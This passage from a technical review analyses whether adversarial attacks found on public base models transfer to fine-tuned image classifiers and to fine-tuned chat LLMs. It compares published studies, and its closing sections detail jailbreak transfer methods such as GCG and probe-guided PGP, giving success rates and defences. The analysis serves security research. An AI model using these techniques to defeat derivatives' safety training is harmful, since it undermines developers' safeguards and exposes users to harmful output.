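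The order reverses when AugReg is the base. On the same house-number dataset, both DTA and NRDM did better against the fully fine-tuned model than against either adapter-tuned model. Neither the dataset alone nor full fine-tuning alone can therefore explain why the fully fine-tuned DINO derivative was protected, because full fine-tuning on the same task didn't protect the AugReg derivative.

For MAE on CIFAR-10, the measured effect of full fine-tuning depends on the attack. Under NRDM, the ASR is 77% with AdaptFormer and 33% with full fine-tuning. DTA and PAP, tested on the same derivatives with the same pixel limit, show no difference between the two methods.

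The remaining comparison used a base that was already hard to attack, a version of XCiT (a relative of the ViT) that its developers had trained on attacked ImageNet images. All three attacks did far worse on its derivatives, with ASRs well below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA. Clean accuracy was similar for the two methods, but LoRA's ASR was almost 10 points higher. AdaptFormer performed too poorly on this base to compare. These results fit the pattern above, in which the fine-tuning method made more difference when the attack was weak relative to the model.

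Small differences in this study may not be reliable. The main results give an ASR of 89.9% for DTA on the fully fine-tuned AugReg model on SVHN, but a separate comparison of model sizes gives 71.2% for what seems to be the same case. The PAP figures in that comparison are identical to those in the main results for DINO, which may be a copying error. In the size comparison, DTA's average ASR on four datasets fell from 93.1% for a small ViT to 75.3% for a large one, both fully fine-tuned. Zheng and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with adapters, so it's unclear whether the gap between fine-tuning methods widens in larger models.

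### Possible reasons for the conflict

Both studies used MAE as a base model. After full fine-tuning, MAE derivatives kept 87.3% accuracy under Pulfer and colleagues' feature attack but only about 5% under DTA. PAP, a single fixed pattern, was as damaging as DTA. Ban and Dong had already reported a 95.3% attack success rate for PAP on fine-tuned MAE models, with a slightly higher limit on pixel changes, and Zheng and colleagues measured 94.7% on their own models. Full fine-tuning therefore does not in general stop attacks on MAE from transferring. It remains unclear which differences in the attack or the derivatives explain the weaker transfer in Pulfer and colleagues' study.

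Clean errors explain neither the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA in Zheng and colleagues' results nor why the attack looked so harmless in Pulfer and colleagues' results. Zheng and colleagues' ASRs include clean errors, which averaged 14.2% for full fine-tuning, 14.2% for LoRA and 16.1% for AdaptFormer. The equal averages for full fine-tuning and LoRA can't account for the gap between them. The inflation is also small. If every clean error was still an error under attack, DTA must have flipped about 92% of the images that the fully fine-tuned derivatives had classified correctly, and it flipped even more if it accidentally corrected some clean errors. In Pulfer and colleagues' results, clean errors could only make an attack look more harmful than it was.

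Pulfer and colleagues attacked the output of the last block, which was sensible for a frozen base because the head takes that output as its input. On a small frozen DINOv2, attacking the patch tokens after the last block reduced accuracy to 0.1%, compared with 49.9% for the first block and 72.6% for the fifth.

The best layer to attack may be different on a derivative. The output of the last block depends on the weights of all 12 blocks, so a change to any of them during full fine-tuning can alter it. The output of the first block depends only on that block and on the step that turns patches into tokens. Ban and Dong measured how far each layer's weights moved during fine-tuning and found that higher layers moved more. They did not adjust the norm of the difference for the number of weights in a layer, so it tends to be larger for layers with more weights, which favours the higher layers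 of the older convolutional networks in their study. But the pattern also appeared in a ViT, whose blocks are all the same size. They then attacked one layer at a time. Attacks on the middle layers worked best on the data that the bases had learned from, but the lower the layer, the better the attack transferred to the fine-tuned derivatives.

The MAE results on CIFAR-10 support this explanation. With the same derivative and pixel limit, NRDM at the eighth block had an ASR of 33% and DTA had 90%. This 57-point difference is large but smaller than the gap of about 82 points between the two studies on MAE. The two attacks also have different objectives, so the layer may not explain the whole difference. When Zheng and colleagues varied the layer and the objective separately, shallow layers worked best for MAE, and their token-by-token cosine worked better than the plain distance that NRDM uses.

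But attacking deep layers can sometimes work, because DTA was most successful against fully fine-tuned derivatives of AugReg, whose weak points were in the middle and deep blocks. Full fine-tuning may leave a model's deep features mostly unchanged if they already suit the new task.

The perturbations in the two studies probably differed in size much more than their stated limits did. Pulfer and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, and Zheng and colleagues by at most 10. But Pulfer and colleagues also aimed for a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) change of 2.55. Zheng and colleagues set no such target. Their steps against the first block are longer than the whole permitted change, so most pixels should end up at the limit, giving a typical change approaching 10. DTA's perturbations may therefore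 have been almost four times as large as those in the other study. In the first-order theory, the effect on the loss grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation.

Pulfer and colleagues also tried larger perturbations, but only between different public models, not on fine-tuned ones. They crafted attacks on a ViT called iBOT with a typical change of about 6.4. The standard method of taking gradient steps, applied to iBOT's features, transferred badly to DINOv2, leaving 85.5% accuracy compared with 90.5% without an attack. A stronger method called SIA, which randomly transforms parts of the image while computing the gradients, left only 39.2% with the same budget. On MSN, the standard method left 75.1% and SIA left 17.9%. A fully fine-tuned derivative starts from the base's own weights, so one would expect it to be at least as easy a target as an unrelated model. Neither study tested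 SIA with this larger budget on the derivatives that survived in the main experiment, but it would quite likely have broken many of them.

**Fine-tuning data and length.** Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images. None of the ten datasets in the other study has even a tenth as many. A single pass over ImageNet involves as many images as 17 passes over SVHN, so full fine-tuning may have moved the weights much further. This would explain why LoRA derivatives stayed exposed in both studies and fully fine-tuned ones in only one. Unfortunately, Pulfer and colleagues don't report the learning rate or the number of passes, and neither study measured the overall weight distance of its derivatives or varied the length of training. (Later experiments that vary steps and learning rate address this directly.)

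The number of training images can't be the whole explanation. The Food and SVHN (house number) datasets contain similar numbers of images, but DTA's ASR on the fully fine-tuned DINO derivatives was 98.9% for Food and 37.1% for SVHN. House numbers look much less like ImageNet photographs than food does, so fine-tuning on them may have changed the model's features more. But that wouldn't explain why the ImageNet derivatives resisted attack, since they were trained on the same kind of images as their bases.

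Fine-tuning on attacked images can give a model a lot of protection against the same attack, though the protection may not extend to other attacks. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned AugReg on CIFAR-10 images that they had attacked with DTA, using a smaller limit on pixel changes than in the test. The resulting model correctly classified 87.8% of the test images attacked with DTA, compared with 8.1% after ordinary full fine-tuning. Training on images attacked with PAP gave 97.9% accuracy against PAP but only 26.3% against DTA.

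The papers rule out errors on clean images as the explanation for the gap between the studies. They also show that the choice of layer and objective can change the ASR by more than 50 points, but the gap is larger than that. They can't separate the effect of the budget from that of the amount of training. Running DTA on the ImageNet derivatives with both budgets would do much to separate the two. If DTA succeeded at 40 decibels, that would mean the original attack was poorly suited to derivatives, whereas failure even with the larger budget would mean the fine-tuning had removed or moved the weakness.

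Until someone does this, the high accuracies after full fine-tuning are best read as the failure of two particular attacks with small perturbations, not as an estimate of how safe such derivatives are. DTA's average is a better guide to what a capable attacker could do with a larger budget, although it probably overstates the attacker's success a little. Zheng and colleagues tuned the settings of every attack and reported the best results, and Ban and Dong likewise reported the best of four stages of PAP's optimisation. An attacker who can't query the derivative can't see which settings or stage work best on it.

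### Transfer between parameter-efficient methods

Both studies suggest that LoRA models are almost as vulnerable as the base, but a third study found much weaker transfer to adapters. In *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification*, Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one ViT on 19 small tasks with 1,000 training images each. They used a linear head on the frozen base and four parameter-efficient methods, which were LoRA, AdaptFormer, visual prompt tuning (which adds 20 trainable tokens to the input) and an earlier kind of adapter placed in sequence with the existing layers. They then crafted attacks on the model produced by each method and tried them on the others.

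Each attack was therefore crafted on a fine-tuned model rather than the base. The linear-head model is the closest to what an attacker with only the base would have, because all its weights below the head are the base's. But its head was trained on the target task's data, which should give an attacker using it an advantage over one who has only the base. The next table gives average accuracy in percent.

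| Target | No attack | Attack from the linear-head model | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual prompts | 59.5 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Sequential adapters | 67.4 | 52.8 | 31.3 |
| AdaptFormer | 68.7 | 49.8 | 31.0 |
| LoRA | 67.7 | 53.1 | 32.0 |

Against LoRA, the transferred attack lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, about 41% of the 35.7-point drop from the white-box attack. The share was 40% for sequential adapters, 50% for AdaptFormer and 66% for visual prompts. Pulfer and colleagues found a much stronger effect, with a task-specific attack from the frozen base leaving LoRA derivatives at 5% or 6% accuracy.

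The budget is not an obvious explanation this time. Ruan and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by at most 2.55, the same as the typical change at 40 decibels. However, their attack was weak and took only five steps. Even the white-box version left nearly a third of the images correctly classified, so there was little margin for the attack to lose effectiveness in transfer.

The tasks may also have mattered. On one group of eight tasks, the linear head reached only 35.9% accuracy without an attack and LoRA reached 55.1%, so the base's features were poorly suited to those tasks and LoRA must have changed them substantially. Models that had already learned from ImageNet photographs probably needed to change less to classify ImageNet. If so, LoRA models were almost completely vulnerable in the earlier experiments partly because the tasks required little change to the base's features.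 DTA's results are evidence against limiting the vulnerability to such tasks, since it broke LoRA derivatives on ten varied datasets, but its perturbations were up to four times as large.

Ruan and colleagues also found that attacks transferred best between similar methods. Perturbations crafted on the sequential adapters left AdaptFormer with 40.7% accuracy and LoRA with 49.1%. Perturbations crafted on AdaptFormer left the sequential adapters with 40.1% and LoRA with 47.8%. Both attacks did more damage than the one from the linear-head model, which left these three targets with 49.8% to 53.1%. An attacker who fine-tunes the base to make a stand-in could therefore do more damage by using an adapter similar to the target's. The stand-ins in this experiment were trained on the target's own data, however, so the gain would probably be smaller for an attacker who had to guess the task.

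## Fine-tuning only some of the layers

When a developer freezes the first layers of a public base model and trains the rest, the frozen layers compute exactly the same functions in the private derivative as in the public model. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) showed how an attacker can exploit this.

Let K be the number of frozen layers, T(x) their output for an image x, and G the private layers that follow. The derivative's answer is

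S(x) = G(T(x))

The attacker picks a source image x, such as a photo of one person, and a target image t, such as a photo of someone else. Working on the base, the attacker alters the source image until the frozen layers give the same output for the altered image x′ as for the target. Then

S(x′) = G(T(x′)) = G(T(t)) = S(t)

and the derivative must put both images in the same class. This is true for any G, so it makes no difference how many private layers there are or how long the developer trained them. (Some networks have shortcuts that carry data past a few layers. There the argument applies to whole blocks instead of single layers.)

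In practice, the limit on pixel changes rules out a perfect match, so the attacker makes the two outputs as close as the limit allows. The private layers can then affect whether the attack works. If G never stretches a distance by more than a factor of L, the derivative's scores for the two images differ by at most L times the remaining mismatch. The attack is certain to work only if a difference of that size is too small to change the top class.

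The argument weakens once fine-tuning changes the layers that the attacker relied on. Suppose a layer outputs x₁ + x₂. The inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give 4, so later layers receive the same value for both. If fine-tuning changes the layer's weights from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9), the outputs become 4.2 and 3.8. Later layers now receive different values, but their outputs may still be similar because the gap is small. The attacker can instead match an earlier layer that is still frozen, where the guarantee holds, but this takes larger pixel changes because early layers preserve more of the image's detail. Full fine-tuning leaves no layer frozen, so the guarantee holds only if the images themselves are identical.

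Putting a LoRA adapter in every block also removes the guarantee, because each block then computes something slightly different. Zheng and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability of adapter-tuned models to the base's fixed parameters, but this explanation holds only to the extent that the adapters leave the features nearly unchanged.

### Moving the freezing point

Most of the experiments on partial fine-tuning described here used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small pattern detectors and were the standard image models before vision transformers. For each of four tasks, Wang and colleagues tried training only the head, some of the layers, and all of the layers, then kept the most accurate derivative.

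For each task, they then attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images that the derivative had classified correctly. A targeted attack succeeds if the derivative assigns the image to the target's class. In a non-targeted attack, the attacker tries five target images and keeps the closest match, and any wrong class counts as a success. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Base | Layers frozen | Targeted | Non-targeted |
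|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6 | 100 |
| Irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7 | 95.4 |
| Flowers | ResNet50 | 0 of 50 | 1.1 | 37.3 |

Targeted success falls steeply as the developer freezes fewer layers. But the four derivatives differ in task and in the limit on visible change to the image, and they don't all share the same base. The freezing point also depended on the task. VGG-Face had already learned to tell faces apart, so training only a new head gave 98.6% accuracy on the new faces. The same method gave only 43.6% on flowers. The flower task probably needed larger changes as well as changes to more layers, and the table doesn't separate their effects.

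The non-targeted result for irises is weak evidence of inheritance. That derivative was so sensitive to noise that deleting 2% of an image's pixels at random cut its accuracy from 88% to 52%, and non-targeted attacks succeeded nearly every time, whichever layer they aimed at. The targeted result is much stronger evidence, because a random mistake would rarely match one particular person out of 1,000.

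For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran a standard white-box attack on each base's original classes and tried the images on the derivatives, where fewer than 0.3% worked. They attribute this to the derivative's different output layer, but the images may also have crossed the base's decision boundary so narrowly that a slight change to it stopped them from working. Even the noise-sensitive iris model withstood these images, which suggests that the perturbations were tiny.

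Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, also crafted attacks using the base's original classes, but let each pixel change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Their derivative was a frozen ResNet with a new output layer for CIFAR-10. The attacks raised its error rate from 22.1% to 66.2%, so replacing the output layer does not by itself stop such attacks. But random noise of the same magnitude raised the error rate to 44.4%, which means that about half of the increase required no knowledge of the base. Only the remaining 22 points are evidence of an inherited weakness.

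### Does the attacker need to know where the freezing stops?

Wang and colleagues repeated their attack on different layers of each base. This experiment is better controlled than the comparison between tasks, because the derivative stays the same.

For faces, with 15 layers frozen, targeted attacks succeeded more than 88% of the time when they matched layer 13 or a deeper one, but no more than 1.2% of the time at layer 10 and below. An attacker could therefore choose a layer two short of the last frozen one with little loss of success, but at five short the attack almost always failed. For traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen layer. Attacks on earlier layers did worse because those layers are harder to match, and attacks on later layers did worse because fine-tuning had changed them. The fully fine-tuned flower derivative had no peak.

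An attacker can often guess the freezing point. Google's tutorial at the time trained only the last layer by default, and a derivative that Wang and colleagues built by following it fell to 96.5% of attacks. If the attacker can query the derivative, it is also possible to test for head-only training. The scores of such a derivative, before conversion to probabilities, are

S(x) = W·T(x) + b

where W and b are the weights and biases of the new head. For each candidate base, the attacker crafts an image whose features T(x) are all close to zero. If the guess is right, only b remains, and its entries turn out to be nearly equal. Wang and colleagues measured the inequality of the outputs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal. Across seven derivatives it was at most 0.058 for the correct base and above 0.44 for every wrong one. The traffic-sign and flower derivatives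 always scored above 0.83, so a high value for every candidate means either that the base isn't on the list or that the developer trained more than the head. In the second case, the attacker can try different layers on a small set of images and see which works best, which takes a few more queries.

### Attacks that need no target image

To match a target, an attacker needs an image that the derivative already assigns to the desired class, and someone trying to get past a face-recognition login may not have one. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, designed an attack for this case. They froze VGG-Face up to its last layer and trained a new output layer to recognise five people.

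The attack searches for an image that gives one of the 4,096 features just before the output layer a huge value, and makes all the others zero. If feature i has the value a, the gap between the scores of two classes is

(W₁ᵢ − W₂ᵢ) × a

where W₁ᵢ and W₂ᵢ are the weights that the two classes put on that feature. Rezaei and Liu aimed for a = 1000. Even if the two weights differ by only 0.01, the gap is then 10, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. Almost any output layer will therefore be confident about one class or another, and the attacker doesn't need to know its weights.

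The derivative accepted 87.8% of these images as one of the five people with at least 99% confidence, compared with 12.6% of photos of random strangers. Rezaei and Liu also trained a derivative with an extra class for rejecting strangers. It rejected all the random photos but accepted 78.2% of the crafted images, which is strong evidence that the attack exploited the base model.

The attacker can start from a blank image and change its pixels without limit, so these images are not slightly altered photographs. They are also easy to detect, because the attack aims for a feature value of 1000, while the largest that Rezaei and Liu saw for a real face was about 47. When they aimed for 50 instead, success dropped to well below 1%.

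Rezaei and Liu also varied the number of private layers on top of the frozen base. With one, two and three new layers, the attack's success rate was 87.8%, 86.5% and 85.7%. This fits the frozen-layer argument that extra private layers can do little to correct features that are already wrong. Retraining the base's own layers reduced the success rate more clearly, but it also made the derivative less accurate, because they had few training images. They still judged the attack effective and concluded that retraining more layers was not a good defence.

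Small datasets limit how many layers can be fine-tuned. When Wang and colleagues cut the face dataset from 90 to 50 images per person, freezing only 13 layers and training the rest gave 19.1% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for training only the head.

### When every layer changes

The number of layers changed does not by itself determine how much protection fine-tuning gives. Wang and colleagues followed a PyTorch tutorial to fine-tune a base model to distinguish ants from bees. Targeted attacks succeeded 88.0% of the time when they trained only the head and 87.4% when they trained every layer. They suggest that the weights barely changed because training lasted only 25 passes at a learning rate of 0.001. The flower derivative, which mostly withstood their attack, had 150 passes at a rate of 0.01. The comparison with flowers is not entirely fair, since with two classes any mistake counts as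 a targeted success, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two ant-and-bee derivatives.

*Renofeation* has the best-controlled comparison of this kind. It used one base, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and five small datasets. Besides head-only and ordinary full fine-tuning, it tested two variants of full fine-tuning that keep the derivative close to the base, one by penalising changes to the weights and the other by penalising changes to the features. The control was a ResNet-18 trained from random weights.

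The attack was a version of Rezaei and Liu's, which increases one feature just before the base model's output layer. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that the attack turned into errors.

| Training | Dogs | Birds | Actions | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 96.1 | 96.5 | 92.5 | 89.0 | 86.4 |
| Full, with feature penalty | 95.7 | 58.8 | 93.5 | 79.7 | 43.7 |
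| Full, with weight penalty | 94.1 | 50.1 | 92.2 | 66.7 | 16.8 |
| Full | 89.4 | 50.3 | 73.8 | 54.8 | 14.1 |
| From random weights | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 3.0 |

Each pixel could change by 40% of its full range, about ten times the limit Zheng and colleagues used, so the rates are probably much higher than a stealthy attack would achieve. But the same limit applied to the networks trained from random weights, and they rarely failed, so most of the damage to the other derivatives came from what they shared with the base.

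In the middle three rows, fine-tuning changes every layer, yet the attack's success ranges from 14% to 96%. The feature penalty made the attack more successful on all five datasets, and the weight penalty did so on four. The size of the change therefore matters even when the number of changed layers is the same, and changes to the features seem to matter more than changes to the weights.

How much full fine-tuning protects a derivative also depends on the task. It gave almost no protection on dog images, where it made the classifier slightly less accurate than training the head alone. *Renofeation* describes these images as a subset of the base's own training data. Full fine-tuning reduced attack success the most on birds and flowers, where it improved accuracy by 7 to 11 points. A plausible explanation is that full fine-tuning breaks the attack mainly when the new task requires new features.

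Another experiment in the paper separates the effect of shared weights from that of shared features. The derivative started from random weights, but a penalty during training pushed it to imitate the base's features on the new dataset. The attack still succeeded on 60.8% of the action images and 32% on average across the five datasets. When the derivative started from the base's weights, with the same kind of penalty, the average was 74%. A derivative can therefore inherit a weakness without inheriting any weights, although the attack succeeds considerably more often when it does inherit them.

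*Renofeation* presents a defence of the same name, based on this result. The defence adds two techniques to the imitation training, randomly dropping features and averaging the weights from many points in training. Both make the imitation less exact. On the action images, the average feature distance from the base rose from 0.72 to 1.06 and attack success fell to 7.2%. Distances are hard to compare between tasks, though. Before these additions, the flower derivative was the closest to its base, at 0.56, but the attack succeeded on only 14.3% of its images.

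Wang and colleagues also changed the feature distance deliberately, by unfreezing all the layers of their face derivative and retraining it to keep its features at least a chosen distance from the base's. Targeted success fell from 92.6% to 30.9%, while accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 95.7%. Non-targeted success stayed at 91.5%, so the altered images still made the derivative misidentify faces, but much less often as the intended person.

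An attacker can succeed without knowing which layers were frozen. The attack in *Renofeation* always aimed at the layer just before the output, which is the wrong target under the frozen-layer argument whenever fine-tuning has changed the layers below it. It still caused errors on 89% of the dog images after ordinary full fine-tuning. Knowing which layers were frozen helps most when fine-tuning has changed the other layers a lot.

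### Replacing selected weights

A developer can also choose which individual weights to keep. In *ReMoS*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) run the new task's data through the base model and record how often each neuron is active. They use these frequencies and the magnitudes of the weights to decide which weights the task needs, then reset the others and fine-tune the model.

In initial measurements, after ordinary fine-tuning, 58% of attacks aimed at the layer before the output worked on image derivatives, as did 53% of attacks guided by neuron activity. Two word-substitution attacks on language models worked 65% and 95% of the time. Resetting weights reduced inherited adversarial weaknesses by 40% in language models and by 63% to 78% in image models, whose accuracy fell by less than 2%.

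Resetting a small share of the weights before fine-tuning can reduce inherited failures more than ordinary fine-tuning, which is free to change every weight. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) reports that on ResNet-18 the share of inherited failures was 44% after ordinary fine-tuning and 20% with ReMoS, which resets only about 10% of that network's weights. The paper's own method, which removes more of the irrelevant weights, lowered the share to 12%. This is further evidence that the number of changed weights or layers is a poor guide to how many failures a derivative inherits. A reset also changes a weight far more than fine-tuning usually does.

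The position of the discarded weights probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that these weights were mainly in the higher layers, and one of their attacks targets features those layers produce. An attack on the first few layers might survive the procedure better.

### What this implies for transformers

The frozen-layer argument doesn't depend on convolution, so it applies equally to a transformer with frozen blocks. Head-only training is the simplest case, and Pulfer and colleagues' feature attack succeeded on a frozen DINOv2 model, as one would expect from the argument.

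If a developer fine-tunes only the last two blocks of a 12-block vision transformer, the first ten still respond to an attacked image exactly as they do in the base model, so any damage to their features reaches the last two blocks intact. Those two blocks could in principle learn to correct the damage, but ordinary training doesn't teach them to because it includes no attacked images. Fine-tuning them should therefore protect a derivative of MAE very little, since MAE's weak points are in the first few blocks. It might do more to protect a derivative of AugReg, whose last two blocks are the easiest to attack, although the attack by Zheng and colleagues also succeeded against AugReg derivatives in which every layer had changed.

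Training only the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output, is the opposite case because it changes every layer slightly. In the two-input example, adding any constant to x₁ + x₂ shifts both outputs equally, so they still match. The same would be true of a deep network if all its layers were linear, however large the constants were. Real transformers have nonlinear steps between layers, so the outputs would match only approximately, and less closely the more the biases changed.

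## Language models and jailbreak prompts found on the base

Tan and colleagues measured how often jailbreak prompts found on a public chat model also work on its derivatives. According to them, an earlier study of text models, Xu and Wang's *LinkPrompt* (2024), found that adversarial prompts crafted on a public text encoder also worked on classifiers fine-tuned from it. But those prompts only had to make a classifier pick the wrong label, whereas a jailbreak has to make a chat model write a harmful answer.

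### Results on forty derivatives

Tan and colleagues started with eight public chat models of roughly 7 to 13 billion weights: two sizes of Llama 2, plus Llama 3, DeepSeek, Qwen, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Baichuan2. All eight had already had safety training. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on five datasets, producing 40 derivatives. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, CodeAlpaca and CodeEvol contain programming tasks, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The researchers then crafted a jailbreak prompt on the base model for each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and tried the prompts on the derivatives.

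GCG prompts found on the base had an average TSR of 9.4% to 39.6%, depending on the base. White-box GCG on the derivatives succeeded 29.6% to 70.2% of the time. An attacker with access only to the base therefore does much worse than one with white-box access to the derivative.

The researchers' own attack, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), did far better. It also starts from the base, but the attacker fine-tunes stand-in models from the base to learn which prompts are likely to transfer. Its average TSR ranged from 62.6% to 89.0%, higher than white-box GCG's for every base. PGP is a stronger attack than GCG, so this doesn't mean that having the base is better than having the derivative.

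The next table shows the percentage of prompts that worked on the base and still worked after fine-tuning (TSR divided by the success rate on the base) for four of the attacks, averaged over the eight bases.

| Attack | Success on the base | TSR on derivatives | Share of working prompts that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 48.0 | 21.9 | 46 |
| AutoDAN | 59.5 | 37.3 | 63 |
| SCAV | 73.9 | 50.0 | 68 |
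| PGP | 94.5 | 75.9 | 80 |

AutoDAN mutates and selects whole prompts, and SCAV uses the model's hidden states to guide its search. PGP works on nearly every request on the base model, which accounts for about half of its advantage over GCG. The rest comes from its prompts being more likely to keep working after fine-tuning.

The survival rate on the same derivatives therefore depends heavily on the attack. GCG's prompts may be unusually fragile. TUJA adds guidance from hidden states to GCG's search, and only 42% of its working prompts survived, slightly fewer than GCG's. Tan and colleagues also ran PGP with a GCG-style search on Llama-2-7B, and its average TSR fell from 69.6% to 56.6%. A gradient search fits a string of tokens closely to one set of weights, so the string may stop working when those weights change slightly.

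The results don't depend much on the choice of harmful requests. On two other collections, HarmBench and MaliciousInstruct, PGP's average TSR ranged from 54.4% to 93.4%, and GCG's from 8.0% to 40.8%. The successes also don't seem to be errors by the judge. Two annotators read 50 of PGP's successful outputs from an Alpaca derivative of Llama-2-7B. They classed 37 as specific and usable, 13 as partly so, and none as incoherent.

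The choice of fine-tuning dataset had surprisingly little effect on transfer. GSM8K has about 8,000 examples and CodeAlpaca about 80,000, so at the same batch size the CodeAlpaca derivatives had ten times as many training steps. Yet PGP's average TSR was 78.3% on the GSM8K derivatives and 76.6% on the CodeAlpaca ones. Its averages for the other three datasets were between 73.1% and 76.3%.

Ban and Dong's idea of attacking the early layers, which change least in image models, did not work well on language models. Tan and colleagues compared five derivatives of Llama-2-7B with their base and found no layers that clearly stayed the same. Their version of the early-layer attack had a TSR of only 1.8% to 11.0%, mainly because it was weak even on the base models, where it worked on only 6% to 23% of requests. Of the prompts that worked on a base, 42% also worked on its derivatives, close to the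 share for GCG.

### Predicting transfer from the base

PGP relies on an experiment that asks whether the base alone contains enough information to predict which prompts will survive fine-tuning. When a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe turns this list, h, into a single score:

score = u·h + b

If the score is positive, the probe predicts that the prompt will transfer. The vector u weights each number in the hidden state, and b shifts the threshold.

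Tan and colleagues needed prompts with known results to fit u and b, so they fine-tuned the base on several datasets to make stand-ins for derivatives and recorded whether each prompt worked on both the base and the stand-in. They took hidden states only from the base. They then tested the probes on a derivative left out of the fitting. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy rose with depth and stayed at around 75% or higher from about the 15th layer, even when the left-out derivative had been fine-tuned on mathematics and none of the stand-ins had.

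How good 75% accuracy is depends on the share of test prompts that transfer. If half transfer, guessing gives 50%. But only about a quarter of all GCG prompts transferred from Llama-2-7B, so in a sample with that mix, always predicting failure would be correct about 75% of the time. Tan and colleagues balanced the test set for a related probe that predicts success on the base, but they don't explicitly say they did so for this one.

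The attack itself provides better evidence. PGP looks for prompts that shift the base's hidden states in two directions, one that the probes associate with success on the base and one that they associate with transfer. In a test on the Alpaca derivative of Llama-2-7B, increasing the weight on transfer from 0.2 to 0.8 raised TSR from 56% to 66%, so the transfer direction contains useful information. But even at the lowest weight, TSR was more than twice GCG's 26% on the same derivative. Without a run that leaves out the transfer direction, it's hard to say how much of PGP's success depends on predicting transfer and how much comes from a better attack on the base.

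TSR on the same derivative rose from 59% with one stand-in to 67% with three. The stand-ins don't need to resemble the target closely. Against a derivative trained on programming tasks, replacing one of three stand-ins with another programming model lowered TSR from 76% to 72%. Letting the attacker query the target to label the prompts helped more, raising the average TSR on Llama-2-7B's derivatives from 69.6% to 79.4%.

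Tan and colleagues suggest that the base's hidden states predict what happens after fine-tuning because safety training occupies certain directions in those states, ordinary fine-tuning mostly preserves this structure, and transferable prompts push the hidden state out of those directions. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe partly detects which prompts work on the base by a wide margin. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) supports both ideas. It reports that a prompt is more likely to transfer when it produces a stronger jailbreak signal and when the two models represent text more similarly.

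On either explanation, the details of an ordinary fine-tune matter less than one might expect, because some prompts will survive most of them.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and preference training

All 40 derivatives in the main results came from full fine-tuning. To compare other methods, Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned every base on Alpaca with rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices. Separately, they applied RLHF to the models they had already fine-tuned on Alpaca. They also rounded the fully fine-tuned models' weights to 8 or 4 bits, as developers often do to save memory. The table gives PGP's average TSR over the eight bases (in percent) and the range of differences from full fine-tuning on the same base (in percentage points).

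| Derivative | Average TSR | Difference from full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.1 | – |
| LoRA | 77.0 | 0 to +4 |
| Full fine-tuning, then RLHF | 66.9 | −13 to −5 |
| Full fine-tuning, 8-bit weights | 76.3 | −3 to +6 |
| Full fine-tuning, 4-bit weights | 73.5 | −5 to +1 |

Full fine-tuning trained more than 1,600 times as many parameters as LoRA, but it lowered the average TSR by only 1.9 points, or 15 prompts out of 800. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered it by 1.6 points without any training. LoRA had the higher TSR on seven bases and tied on the eighth. If there were no real difference, all seven untied results would favor the same method about once in 64 tries. LoRA derivatives may well be slightly more exposed in this experiment, but the difference is too small to matter much in practice.

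This result comes from gentle full fine-tuning, with a single pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, so we can't conclude from it that full fine-tuning in general fails to protect language models. Longer training or a higher rate might widen the gap, although Tan and colleagues found TSR largely stable when they varied both on one base. They also report only one learning rate for their fine-tuning runs. If they used it for LoRA too, the adapters may have changed very little, since developers usually train LoRA at a higher rate than they use for full fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues measured how far full fine-tuning moved each layer of Llama-2-7B but report no such measurement for LoRA, so we can't tell whether the two kinds of delta were similar in size.

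The LoRA derivatives were also slightly less vulnerable than their bases. PGP succeeded on 94.5% of requests on the bases, and its TSR on the LoRA derivatives was 77.0%, so nearly one in five prompts that worked on a base failed even on these derivatives.

RLHF made a clearer difference, with TSR falling on every base, by 8.3 points on average. But these models had been through two rounds of training, so the amount of training may have mattered as much as the kind. RLHF may also have made the models harder to jailbreak by any means, and the comparison includes no white-box attack to test this.

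Training aimed at safety had larger effects than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. When Tan and colleagues added 1,000 harmful requests with refusals to the fine-tuning data, PGP's average TSR fell from 75.9% to 64.9%. A defence called circuit breakers, which uses LoRA to disrupt the hidden states behind harmful answers, lowered it to 58.6%. So a LoRA update designed for safety protected the derivatives much more than a full update designed for ordinary instructions. (Their own defence, which secretly rearranges the base's weights before fine-tuning without changing its outputs, lowered TSR further still.)

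The evidence on larger models comes only from LoRA fine-tuning. PGP's average TSR was 59.2% on derivatives of Llama-2-70B and 54.8% on derivatives of Llama-3-70B. It was higher on the smaller, fully fine-tuned models from the same families, at 69.6% for Llama-2-7B and 75.8% for Llama-3-8B. These figures can't show whether fine-tuning reduces the attack's success more in larger models, because there are no success rates for the 70B bases. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to full fine-tuning at that size.

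### When fine-tuning weakens refusals

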